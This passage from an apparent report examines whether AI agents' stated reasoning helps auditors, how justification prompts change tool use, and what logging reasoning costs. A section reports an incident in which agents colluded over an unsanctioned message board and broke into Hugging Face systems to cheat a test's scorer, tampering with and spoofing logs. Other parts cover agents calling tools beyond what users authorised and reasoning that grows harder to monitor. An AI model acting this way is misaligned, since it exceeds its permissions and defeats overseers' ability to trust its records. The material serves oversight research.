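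Yun and colleagues selected 64 actions and picked one value from each, for instance the account number that received a payment. They then asked where the value came from. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the labels that the agent listed, and m the table that links each label to a record. The records that the agent cited and that also contain the value are:

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B}

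An investigator can find H from the action log by searching for the value. To find J, the investigator also needs the agent's account and the table. In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account number printed on it and cited "in-3". The log shows that the number was on the bill, but the investigator needs the table to learn that "in-3" refers to the bill.

The investigators in this study were two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding the agent's account to the tool log did not help them identify where the value appeared. Luna answered correctly in 60 of 64 cases with the log alone and in 55 with the account added, while Sonnet went from 64 to 63. The differences are too small and the tasks too few to show that the account did harm. There was also little room for improvement, since the log already contained the answer.

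The account let readers say which record the agent had cited, but they made mistakes in doing so. In 28 cases, they could not answer without the table. When the table was missing, the correct response was to say so.

| Reader | Table supplied? | Correctly declined to answer | Correct and supported answer | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 |
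| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 |

(Two of Luna's answers with the table were wrong in other ways.)

Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported claims, 22 were correct. Sonnet would have done well on a test that scored only correctness, but an auditor can't defend a finding that rests on a guess, even a good one. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels got every case right, including those where the right response was to decline to answer. For questions like this, the retailer would do better to use such a program than a language model that reads the log.

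The full records also show that the agents cited a record containing the value in only 24 of the 64 cases. In 18 cases the agent listed no inputs, and in the other 22 none of the records it cited contained the value. The agents were small models, and a record can matter without containing the exact value, but the figures suggest that asking agents for sources is not enough to get useful ones.

The retailer should therefore have the agent cite specific records in its reason, using identifiers the logging software can check, and preserve whatever links each identifier to its record. This makes the citation verifiable, though it can't prove why the agent paid.

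### What automated readers gain from the reasoning

The accounts didn't help Yun and colleagues' readers find facts already in the log. Reasoning should matter more when the reader is looking for an influence that leaves no trace in the actions, such as the customer's threat. Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to detect such influences. The reader is usually another language model, since a company that runs many agents cannot have people read everything.

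Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that automated readers generally do much better with a model's reasoning than with its actions and outputs alone. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that readers with access to the reasoning can, in practice, outperform those that see only outputs. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested small open-weight models on eight question-answering tasks. Readers that saw only the model's answer did much worse overall than those that saw its reasoning, though the gap varied by task.

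Their measure shows what this kind of result means. In some tasks, they told the model that the user guessed a particular answer, which was in fact correct, and a reader had to judge whether the model had relied on the hint. First they estimated how many of the model's correct answers were due to the hint:

R = (accuracy with the hint − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the hint

If the hint raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, then R = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, so at least 37.5% of the correct answers depended on it. The score compares this with the share of correct answers in which the reader detected the hint's influence:

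score = min(share detected / R, 1)

A reader that detected it in 30% of the correct answers would score 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.8. A reader that claimed to detect it every time would score 1, because the formula has no penalty for false alarms. False alarms matter to an auditor because they could lead to blaming an agent, or the team that built it, for something that did not happen. The tasks are also much simpler than a real investigation. The reader knew which influence to look for, but the retailer may not have thought of the threat.

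The advantage of reading the reasoning may also shrink as models improve. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI researchers have said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Others have found that Astra can solve complex problems without writing any reasoning. If a model can reach a decision without writing down the steps, the log may contain little of what led to it.

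Wang and colleagues discuss two possible causes. More capable models may need to write less, or Astra may be a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times and so does more computation before it writes anything. The second explanation is speculation about Astra's design, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the looped models they tested were systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size. Whatever the cause, a retailer that switches to a newer model may find its logs less informative than before.

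### Explaining the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, investigators had to explain what a large number of real agents had done. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, when they broke into systems at Hugging Face. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but coordinated the attack over an unsanctioned message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to work at OpenAI for a total of six days, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR and OpenAI published their findings on the same day in August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

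By Kuan's account, only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved at Hugging Face. Much more evidence survived at OpenAI, where the investigators had transcripts of the agents' work and the contents of the message board. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology website noze, reports that the board held more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

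These records changed the explanation of the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the findings in a post with the same title as the report, says the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. From the record of the break-in alone, it would have been hard to tell that motive from an attempt to steal the answers, which is the obvious suspicion when an agent breaks into another company during a test.

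The agents' messages may have been enough to establish the motive without their private reasoning. Agents that coordinate have to tell each other what they are trying to do, and because they post messages by calling a tool, a complete action log would include those messages. A single agent such as the retailer's has no other agents to inform, so its reasoning may be the only place where it mentions a purpose.

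Recorded reasoning can also show why an agent did not act. One agent decided not to take part in the attack. In a passage that a reader quoted on the report's page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the agent inferred that another agent was probably behind a suspicious account and judged the behaviour malicious. An action log does not show whether an agent refused to join an attack or never noticed it, because it makes no call in either case. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know which agents behaved well and why.

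The investigators could not assume that the records were accurate. Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to deceive the scoring program, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A falsified transcript can mislead investigators about both the agent's reasons and its actions, so they also need records the agent could not reach, such as a server's own log of connections.

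OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence. It defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, though Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) covers events from 26 June. The report says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. But a commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's access terms as extremely restrictive, and according to Forlini's headline, the company still hadn't disclosed everything. Outsiders have to rely on the investigators' reading of most of the reasoning.

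A log can't answer every question about an agent's action. As The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to trace the behaviour to specific training runs where possible. Stored reasoning could help with the first two questions. For the third, someone has to run the agent in those other circumstances, and tracing behaviour to training runs requires training data that only the developer has. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

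### Do people judge better with a trace?

A person eventually has to read the records and decide whether the agent acted properly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and displays a trace with its plan, its actions, the reasons for them, summaries and screenshots.

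In the first study, participants used the agent themselves and often missed its mistakes. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had not found the price of a youth ticket and estimated it instead, which only three of the six participants noticed. The participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

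The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain some of the difference.

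When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which is more worrying for anyone who keeps a reasoning log. If the refund agent's log shows that it counted the days, mentioned a damage report and applied the exception, the work looks careful, and a reviewer might likewise approve it without checking that the report is in the file.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace, and compared it with the original display. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

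| Measure | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 participants. The overall increase in confidence and the reduction in time are also uncertain, since both confidence intervals include zero. The interval for the increase in confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero. So the study suggests that a better presentation can make people more confident in wrong answers, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

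The interface's annotations may explain some of this. The researchers wrote them by hand and followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a green check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Any tool that summarizes an agent's reasoning for reviewers could pass on the agent's errors in the same way.

Two other studies had more encouraging results but asked easier or more subjective questions. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested eight people on looking up facts about agents' runs, such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced. Participants took 90 seconds per question with the paper's interface and 145 with the standard display. They got 93% right with the paper's interface and 80% with the standard display, though one low score pulled down the standard display's average. They did not have to judge whether the agent had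 acted correctly.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, address an agent's reasons more directly. They interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents, all of whom had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. They then built an interface that shows a long run as a tree, with the options the agent chose, postponed or ruled out and its rationale for each. In a test with 14 participants, people said that the agent's decisions were clearer and the work less demanding than with an ordinary chat display. These are the participants' own impressions, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people can feel more confident without being right more often.

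None of these experiments tests whether the reasoning itself helps. The studies that compared displays gave people access to the full trace, or to the same kinds of information, in every condition, so their results show the effect of presentation. Yun and colleagues compared the same action log with and without the agent's account, but they used language models as readers and asked them where information came from, not whether an action was justified.

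The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could collect cases in which they know whether the agent broke a rule, give some reviewers only the action log, and give others the same log with the agent's reasoning. They could then compare the reviewers' verdicts, confidence and speed. Some cases should contain plausible reasoning for a wrong action, because reviewers who read it could judge worse than those who see only the actions.

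## Does having to state a reason change what the agent does?

Requiring an agent to state its reason before it calls a tool may change what it does. A reviewer who reads the log later can't stop a bad refund, but an agent that has to give a reason first might decide not to issue it. Writing out a reason might also lead the agent to issue a refund it would otherwise have refused. Developers should therefore test the requirement like any other change to the prompt.

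### Two ways a request can affect the call

Let x be the agent's ordinary prompt, q the instruction to give a reason, r the reason it writes and a the action. The probability of an action is then

P(a | x, q) = Σᵣ P(r | x, q) · P(a | x, q, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasons the agent might write. The reason can affect the action, as it did when Mouseli and Moayedi's file agent followed swapped reasoning. But q also appears in the last term, so the instruction can have an effect of its own, whatever the agent writes. Telling the agent to name the rule that permits each refund also reminds it that refunds have rules.

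In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When they removed the statement of what was authorised from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The user supplied that statement, so the result shows the effect of instructions, not of the agent giving its own reasons.

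Neither effect necessarily makes the agent more careful. When Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to change a model's decision about a tool call, the model often rationalised the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it. Writing a reason can lead an agent to test an action, but it can also give the agent a justification for going ahead.

### Justifying each call from the user's words

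The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, who studied agents that look up more private data than the user asked for. They wrote 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, and gave the agent six tools in each area. For every request they identified M, the smallest set of tools that the user's literal words require, and compared it with A, the set the agent called:

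scope inflation = |A| / |M|

completion = |A ∩ M| / |M|

privacy exposure = the number of categories of personal data returned by each call outside M, added up

In one of their examples, a user says, "Give me an update on my finances." By their standard, this requires only the checking account balance. The agent also looked up the savings balance (two categories of data), recent transactions (four), the user's cards (three) and the account details (four, including digits of the social security number). It made five lookups when one was required, so scope inflation is 5/1 = 5. Completion is 1, and privacy exposure is the number of data categories in the four extra lookups, 2 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 13.

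The second measure, completion, shows only that the agent called the necessary tools, not that it used the right arguments or answered the question. The standard for M is also strict, since many people who ask about their finances would want more than one balance. But when human annotators judged 340 of the excess calls, they considered 71.2% unwanted and only 11.8% wanted, so a reduction in scope is mostly an improvement.

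Zhang and colleagues then tried a prompt they call SelfAudit. The agent lists the calls it plans to make, states why each is necessary, and identifies the words in the request that justify it. It removes any call it cannot justify this way and makes the rest. When a user asked for a checking account balance, Qwen3.6-Plus planned three calls but dropped the ones for transactions and savings because the user had mentioned neither.

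A test of requiring agents to state a reason covered four models that tended to overreach. It used only vague and moderately specific requests, because precise requests caused few problems. Scope inflation fell by 26% and privacy exposure by 43%, while task completion fell by 5%.

The method depends partly on tool descriptions sharing vocabulary with what users typically say. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the descriptions to reduce this overlap in a pilot with 50 requests, the method cut scope inflation by 18% instead of 28%. The effect reversed for one model, DeepSeek-v3 from 2024, whose scope inflation rose by 24% and privacy exposure by 26%. That model had been making too few calls, and its completion also rose by 17%, so the prompt seems to have made it generally more active.

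### A reason with nothing at stake

SelfAudit combines a request for reasons with an order to drop calls. Zhang and colleagues separated the two:

| Prompt | Scope inflation | Completion | Privacy exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 2.28 | 0.94 | 2.26 |
| Justify each call | 2.42 | 0.96 | 2.46 |
| Remove unnecessary calls | 1.74 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Justify, then remove | 1.68 | 0.89 | 1.29 |

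Agents that only had to justify their calls looked up slightly more private data than agents with no special instruction. Privacy exposure rose by 8% to 22% in three of the four models and fell by 2% in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models treat a stated reason as permission. In a related test, the agent gave generic explanations and then made every planned call. Scope inflation fell by 3%, which could easily be chance.

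They read that second test as a sign that SelfAudit works because it ties reasons to the user's words. The test can't show this, because the generic version also left out the removal step. Their other results suggest that removal accounts for nearly all of the reduction in scope inflation. A single sentence telling the agent to call only the tools strictly required by the user's exact words cut scope inflation by 24%, almost as much as the full procedure.

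An agent's filter on its own calls can fail because the agent can find a reason for nearly any call. In one case, a user asked, "What's the latest on my social media?" and Kimi-K2.7-Code planned five calls. It removed only the analytics, keeping the account settings because "my social media" includes them and the followers because changes in their number count as "latest".

An agent with a reason field or a prompted thought usually has to give a reason, but giving a poor one has no consequence. Such a field may improve a call's arguments a little, as Wei and colleagues found, but developers should not expect it to make the agent more restrained.

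### More reasoning in general

A model asked to justify a tool call has to say what supports that one action. Turning on its thinking mode or raising its effort setting lets it reason more about anything, and it may use the extra reasoning to find more things to do. Zhang and colleagues found that 31.5% of 480 reasoning texts from two Qwen models listed related information the user might also want. Scope inflation averaged 3.99 in those cases and 1.07 in the others. For vague requests, reasoning length had no measurable relation to scope inflation.

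Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that stronger reasoning came with more invented tool use. They wrote queries that required a specific tool, but gave the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one. The right response was to admit that it couldn't help. Another model counted a response as a failure if it made up a tool, used the irrelevant one or answered the query anyway.

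Every reasoning version that Yin and colleagues tested did worse than its ordinary counterpart, but some of the differences are small. With an irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B failed on 36.2% of queries without thinking and 56.8% with it, while Qwen3-32B's failure rate rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%. With no tools available, both models failed less than 10% of the time with or without thinking. Qwen3-8B's increase from 4.1% to 5.4% in that setting is about four more failures in 296 responses.

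The largest effect comes from training. Yin and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that failed on 34.8% of the queries with no tools, and trained two versions to use tools on the same data with the same rewards. The version that had to think before calling a tool then failed on 90.2% of those queries, compared with 41.4% for the version that called tools directly. The version that had to think also scored higher on the training task (0.45 against 0.28), so some of the gap may reflect how strongly training had taught it to use tools. Telling it not to use tools it didn't have only lowered its failure rate to 87.5%.

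These tests concern open-ended reasoning, so they do not show that asking an agent why a refund is permitted leads it to invent a refund tool. Software would also reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The greater danger is that an agent claims to have read a customer file it can't access, though the action log would show that it hadn't.

Reasoning about whether to call a tool can also suppress calls that the agent needs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested this with tasks that models could mostly solve alone, such as small sums, and tasks they almost never could, such as arithmetic with numbers in the trillions. In their Reason-then-Act condition, the model first considered whether it needed a tool. They measured what each avoided call cost:

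cost per saved call = accuracy lost / calls saved per task

With a reasoning step and a prompt that described tools as expensive, Qwen3-14B made 0.67 fewer calls per easy task and lost 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, or 6.6 points per call saved. On hard tasks it made only 0.28 fewer calls and lost 9.7 points, or about 34.7 per call saved. Across six models, the average loss per call saved was 8.8 points on easy tasks and 34.7 on hard ones, compared with 11.3 and 31.5 when the prompt gave the same warning but there was no reasoning step. Reasoning therefore made the models somewhat better at skipping needless calls, but did not help them keep the calls they needed.

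The warning about expense explains part of the drop in accuracy. Under the ordinary prompt, which has no such warning, adding the reasoning step cut Qwen3-14B's calls from 2,211 to 1,589 over 2,250 tasks, while accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 92.0%. That trade is reasonable if calls cost money, though the additional wrong answers may cost more than the calls saved.

Two Llama models from 2024 failed by writing that they would call a tool and then never producing a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger. These drops also worsen the six-model averages. Someone reading only the reasoning log might think the calls had taken place.

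*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar mistakes by a model that directs other agents. In one case, the model decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. When run without thinking, the same model was more likely to try.

The evidence therefore favours a specific instruction over more reasoning in general, provided that the instruction tells the agent what to do when it finds no good reason to act. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) supports this with a different kind of task, in which coding agents were asked to fix a bug that didn't exist and should have changed nothing. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest of four settings increased the rate at which it correctly made no changes from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing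 the prompt had a larger effect. The study concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is an acceptable outcome.

### Reasons in the training examples

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour through the reasons in its training data. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and can call two tools, one to zoom in and one to run code. The model first imitated examples of tool use, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

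One study trained a model on each of three sets of examples of about the same total length. In the first set, each tool-using example had one call, preceded by an average of 623 tokens of reasoning. Those in the second set had two or three calls, with an average of 302 tokens before each, and those in the third had at least four calls, with an average of 161 tokens before each. By the end of reinforcement learning, the model trained on the first set used tools in about 75% of its attempts, compared with about 20% for the second and less than 10% for the third.

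Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of the training. If I is the share of attempts that use a tool, C the success rate of those attempts and D the success rate of the rest, then

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows only while it succeeds more often than answering directly. If the model learns to use tools badly from examples with hasty reasoning, its tool calls succeed less often than direct answers do, and it gradually stops making them.

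The three sets also differ in the number of calls, so comparing them can't show that reasoning made the difference. Hu and colleagues therefore selected the examples from the third set with the longest average reasoning before each call. After the same later training, accuracy across five tests rose from 66.24% to 69.75%. A random selection with a similar mix of tasks and calls reached 68.39%, which leaves 1.36 points for the reasoning. Selecting by total reasoning length gave only 65.15%, because examples with many poorly explained calls can also be long. In another experiment, they cut about half of the reasoning before each call but kept the calls unchanged, and accuracy fell from 67.92% to 65.85%.

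Longer reasons did not consistently lead to better decisions about whether to call a tool. A language model that judged samples of the trained models' work rated the first call as justified more often with longer reasons on one test (43.8% against 18.2%) but less often on another (46.9% against 62.5%). Longer reasons more consistently improved the choice of tool and arguments and the use of the results. These results come from one small model, but a company that trains an agent on its own past runs should be wary of removing the reasons to save tokens.

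### A log that changes what it records

Adding a reasoning log slightly changes how an agent behaves, so a retailer that adds one should test the agent with the log switched on, and test again if it later removes the log to save money. Any rerun of the lamp case must likewise include the request for a reason.

Every call that survives SelfAudit comes with a justification, since the agent removes those without one. A plausible reason in the log is therefore weak evidence that the call was proper. An auditor may learn more from the calls the agent dropped, but these don't appear in the action log, so the software should store the full list of planned calls and the agent's reasons for removing some of them.

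Even so, preventing an unjustified action may matter more than explaining it well, because no later explanation can undo it. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, SelfAudit would reduce needless exposure by about 9,700 categories of personal data over 10,000 requests. But it also sometimes leads the agent to skip a call it needs. If the refund agent decided that the customer's message did not justify opening her file, it would never find the damage report and would refuse a valid claim.

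The retailer can limit that risk by letting the agent read the order and the file freely and applying the filter only to the payment. Before each refund, the agent would have to cite the rule that permits it and the record that shows the rule is met. Software could confirm that the record exists and belongs to the right order, so the check wouldn't rely only on the agent's judgment. If the citation fails, the refund would be held for a person to review.

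## What does the reasoning cost in tokens, money and time?

An operator pays for the model to write each reason and, in most agents, to read it again at every later step, because the text stays in the prompt. A reason written early in a long run therefore costs more than the same words written at the end.

Providers usually charge three different prices per token. Output, the text the model writes, costs the most, and input, the text it reads, costs less. Cached input, text from an earlier call whose processing the provider has saved, costs the least. The provider can reuse that processing only if the beginning of the prompt hasn't changed. Agents benefit a lot from caching because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end.

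### A formula for one run

Suppose an agent makes n model calls in a run and writes r tokens of reasoning in each. If all the reasoning stays in the prompt until the run ends, it adds

extra cost = r · [n · p_out + (n − 1) · p_in + ((n − 1)(n − 2) / 2) · p_cached]

where p_out, p_in and p_cached are the prices of one token of output, new input and cached input. The refund agent's run shows where the terms come from. It has four model calls, three that each request a tool call and one that writes the message to the customer.

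| Reasoning from | In call 1 | In call 2 | In call 3 | In call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | Written | Read as new input | Read from cache | Read from cache |
| Call 2 | – | Written | Read as new input | Read from cache |
| Call 3 | – | – | Written | Read as new input |
| Call 4 | – | – | – | Written |

In a run of four calls, the model writes four passages, reads three of them as new input, and rereads passages from the cache three times. In a run of n calls, it writes n passages and reads all but the last, or n − 1, as new input. The cached readings total 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 2) = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. The passages written and the new-input readings grow in proportion to the number of calls, but the cached readings grow roughly with its square.

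For simplicity, the formula uses the same r for every call and leaves out any surcharge for writing to the cache and any effect of the reasoning on the number of calls.

### Twenty calls at example prices

In a hypothetical run of 20 calls, output tokens cost $20 per million, new input tokens $4 and cached input tokens $0.40. A short reason might be 150 tokens, or about a hundred words, and a passage of native reasoning might be 1,500 tokens.

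| Term | Number of times | Cost with 150 tokens per call | Cost with 1,500 tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 20 | 6.00 cents | 60.0 cents |
| First reading | 19 | 1.14 cents | 11.4 cents |
| Readings from the cache | 171 | 1.03 cents | 10.3 cents |
| Total | | 8.17 cents | 81.7 cents |

Over a million runs, that comes to about $82,000 for the short reasons and $817,000 for the long ones. The refund agent's run of four calls would cost an extra 1.4 cents with short reasons and 14 cents with long ones, both small amounts compared with an $84 refund.

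The cost of reasoning grows faster than the number of calls. With 100 calls, the short reasons cost 65 cents and the long ones $6.50, each about eight times as much as with 20 calls. At these prices, reading old reasoning costs more than writing new reasoning once a run reaches 84 calls. Coding agents can get close to that number. The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 tool calls.

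At least one current model has prices in the same proportion as the example's. For *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a coding agent 2,700 times with the model Kimi K3 and recorded what each kind of token cost at list prices. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the spending. New input accounted for another 13.4% of the spending, leaving 35.5% for cached input, which made up 96.3% of all input tokens. These shares imply that output cost about five times as much per token as new input and about fifty times as much as cached input.

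Absolute prices vary far more. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) lists cloud prices from late May 2026 for six open-weight models, ranging from $0.30 to $3.60 per million tokens. If output cost $3.60 and the other two prices fell in proportion, short reasons would add 1.5 cents to the cost of the 20-call run and long ones would add 15 cents. A retailer should use its own provider's current prices in the formula.

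Operators with their own hardware can pay even less. Wani and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo estimate that one large model costs $0.142 per million tokens on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, compared with $3.60 in the cloud. The estimate assumes the server stays busy for five years, which would take far more work than a retailer's few hundred refunds a day.

### When the cache fails or the reasoning is dropped

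Without a cache, the short reasons in the 20-call run would cost 17.4 cents instead of 8.2, and the rest of the prompt would cost more too. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that cache use can drop abruptly. They ran Claude Code with open-weight models on their own server, and 84.6% to 99.5% of the input came from the cache as long as the server had enough memory. When they raised the number of agents working at once from 15 to 20 on one set of tasks, the share fell from 98.85% to 16.78% because the agents' histories no longer fitted in memory. Longer reasoning takes up more of that memory, so an operator that logs it may run out with fewer agents.

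Some systems remove earlier reasoning from the prompt. If the software does so immediately after each call, only the first term of the formula remains, and the 20-call run costs 6 cents or 60 cents extra, about 27% less. In the agents that Yuan and colleagues describe, however, reasoning stays in the prompt until the agent has finished the user's current request. If the software then deletes an early passage, the prompt no longer matches the cached version from that point on, and the model has to read everything after the deletion as new input. If that is 40,000 tokens, it costs an additional 14.4 cents in the example, more than all twenty short reasons originally cost.

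### Paying for reasoning that the operator cannot read

Providers usually charge the output price for every token of native reasoning, even if they return only a summary. Wani and colleagues calculate costs this way, including for commercial models that hide their reasoning. If a model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and the provider returns a 100-token summary, the retailer pays 3 cents for the full reasoning. An estimate based on the summary's length would be only 0.2 cents, so the retailer should use the token counts in the provider's usage data.

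Hidden reasoning may also add to the cost of later calls, depending on the system. Wani and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily make later prompts longer. But in Bolin's account of Codex, the encrypted reasoning goes into the next prompt, so the operator may well pay for the model to read it again. The first term of the formula therefore applies to any hidden reasoning, but an operator has to check whether the other two do.

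### Storage and reading

Storing the reasons costs far less than generating them. A token of English text is about four characters, so a reason of 150 tokens takes up about 600 bytes. A run with twenty reasons takes up 12 kilobytes, and a million such runs take up 12 gigabytes. Identifiers, hashes and search indexes might make the records ten times as large, or 120 gigabytes. Even at a deliberately high price of $1 per gigabyte per month, keeping them for the six months that the EU's AI Act sets as a minimum for high-risk systems would cost $720, compared with about $82,000 for generating the reasons.

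Reading the recorded reasons can cost much more than generating them. Twenty short reasons come to about 2,000 words, which take about eight minutes to read. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, reading the log of one run costs $4, almost fifty times as much as generating it. A retailer that has someone read 2% of its logs would spend about as much on reading those as on generating all of them.

### How long the agent takes

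Reasoning delays the agent mainly because the model writes one token at a time:

extra time = n · r / tokens written per second

Rereading the reasoning adds little time while the cache works. Yuan and colleagues found that their models spent 91.0% to 98.6% of their processing time generating text. That processing time made up 71% to 98% of each run, and tools took up the rest.

With 15 agents sharing the server, Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model, generated about 30 tokens per second for each. At that speed, a short reason would take 5 seconds, twenty of them would take 100 seconds, and twenty passages of 1,500 tokens would take almost 17 minutes. With 25 agents, when the cache had failed, the rate was only 10.3 tokens per second, so the twenty short reasons would take nearly five minutes.

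Small models on newer chips are much faster. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) gives a time of 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds per token for a model with 1.7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B300, depending on how many users share it. At that rate, a short reason would take between 0.3 and 1 second to write. That is far longer than the few milliseconds Aegis needs to intercept a call, though Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a competing chip and have an interest in making the B300 look slow.

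A customer waiting in a chat window will notice another 100 seconds, unlike one who has sent an email. The delay also matters when an agent has to act before conditions change, for instance when it blocks a suspicious payment.

### Why published measurements differ

Studies of reasoning models give very different impressions of the cost, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Tasks | Measurement | Result |
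|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | Office tasks with files and databases | Output tokens with reasoning, compared with none | 10 to 14 times as many |
| Yuan and colleagues | Coding, data analysis and research with Claude Code | Share of output that is reasoning | 29% to 68% |
| Wani and colleagues | Single test questions | Share of total cost that is reasoning | 94.7% (median) |
| Kim and Huang | Looking up financial figures | All tokens with more reasoning, compared with less | 1.0 to 1.2 times as many |

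The highest multiples come from *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025), which tested agents on routine jobs such as extracting totals from a customer database. It compared five Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, with their native reasoning switched off and on.

| Model | Correct answers | Output tokens per task | Time per task | Points gained per multiple of output |
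|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% → 50.5% | 905 → 12,995 | 55 → 299 seconds | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1% → 62.5% | 632 → 6,663 | 39 → 150 seconds | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% → 69.1% | 449 → 4,930 | 21 → 118 seconds | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.6% → 67.6% | 468 → 4,735 | 30 → 163 seconds | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.1% → 72.7% | 448 → 5,217 | 31 → 212 seconds | 1.25 |

Roig summarises the delay as four to six times as long, though for the last model it is nearer seven. All the figures in the table come from the same type of server, which Roig had not optimised for speed. (Roig gives Qwen3-32B a larger gain in accuracy by using a result from a different type of server as the starting point.)

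The last column applies a measure from Wani and colleagues, which they call the Token Economy Score:

score = percentage points of accuracy gained / (output tokens with reasoning / output tokens without)

Wani and colleagues treat a score of 1 as breaking even, though they say this threshold is only a convention. By that standard, reasoning was worthwhile for two of Roig's five models. But a wrong refund may cost a retailer far more than some extra tokens, and the score leaves out the value of a record that helps someone explain the refund later.

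In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked commercial agents 500 questions, such as what a company's revenue was in a given quarter, and found that reasoning increased token use by at most a fifth. This is compatible with Roig's multiples, which cover output alone, because Kim and Huang counted all tokens, including the input. The average task in Roig's whole evaluation used about 30,000 tokens of input. If that amount stayed the same while Qwen3-14B's output rose elevenfold, from 449 to 4,930 tokens, the total would grow by only about 15%.

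A small increase in total tokens can still be expensive. Suppose reasoning adds a fifth, or 6,000 tokens, to a run that uses 30,000. At the example prices, the added tokens cost 12 cents if the model writes them and 0.24 cents if it reads them from the cache. Kim and Huang conclude that the main drawback of reasoning is latency, not token use, but a comparison of total tokens can't establish that because token prices differ so much.

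Kim and Huang also used a different baseline from Roig's. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off completely, so they compared a low setting with a high one. This makes the increase look smaller than it would against a baseline with no reasoning.

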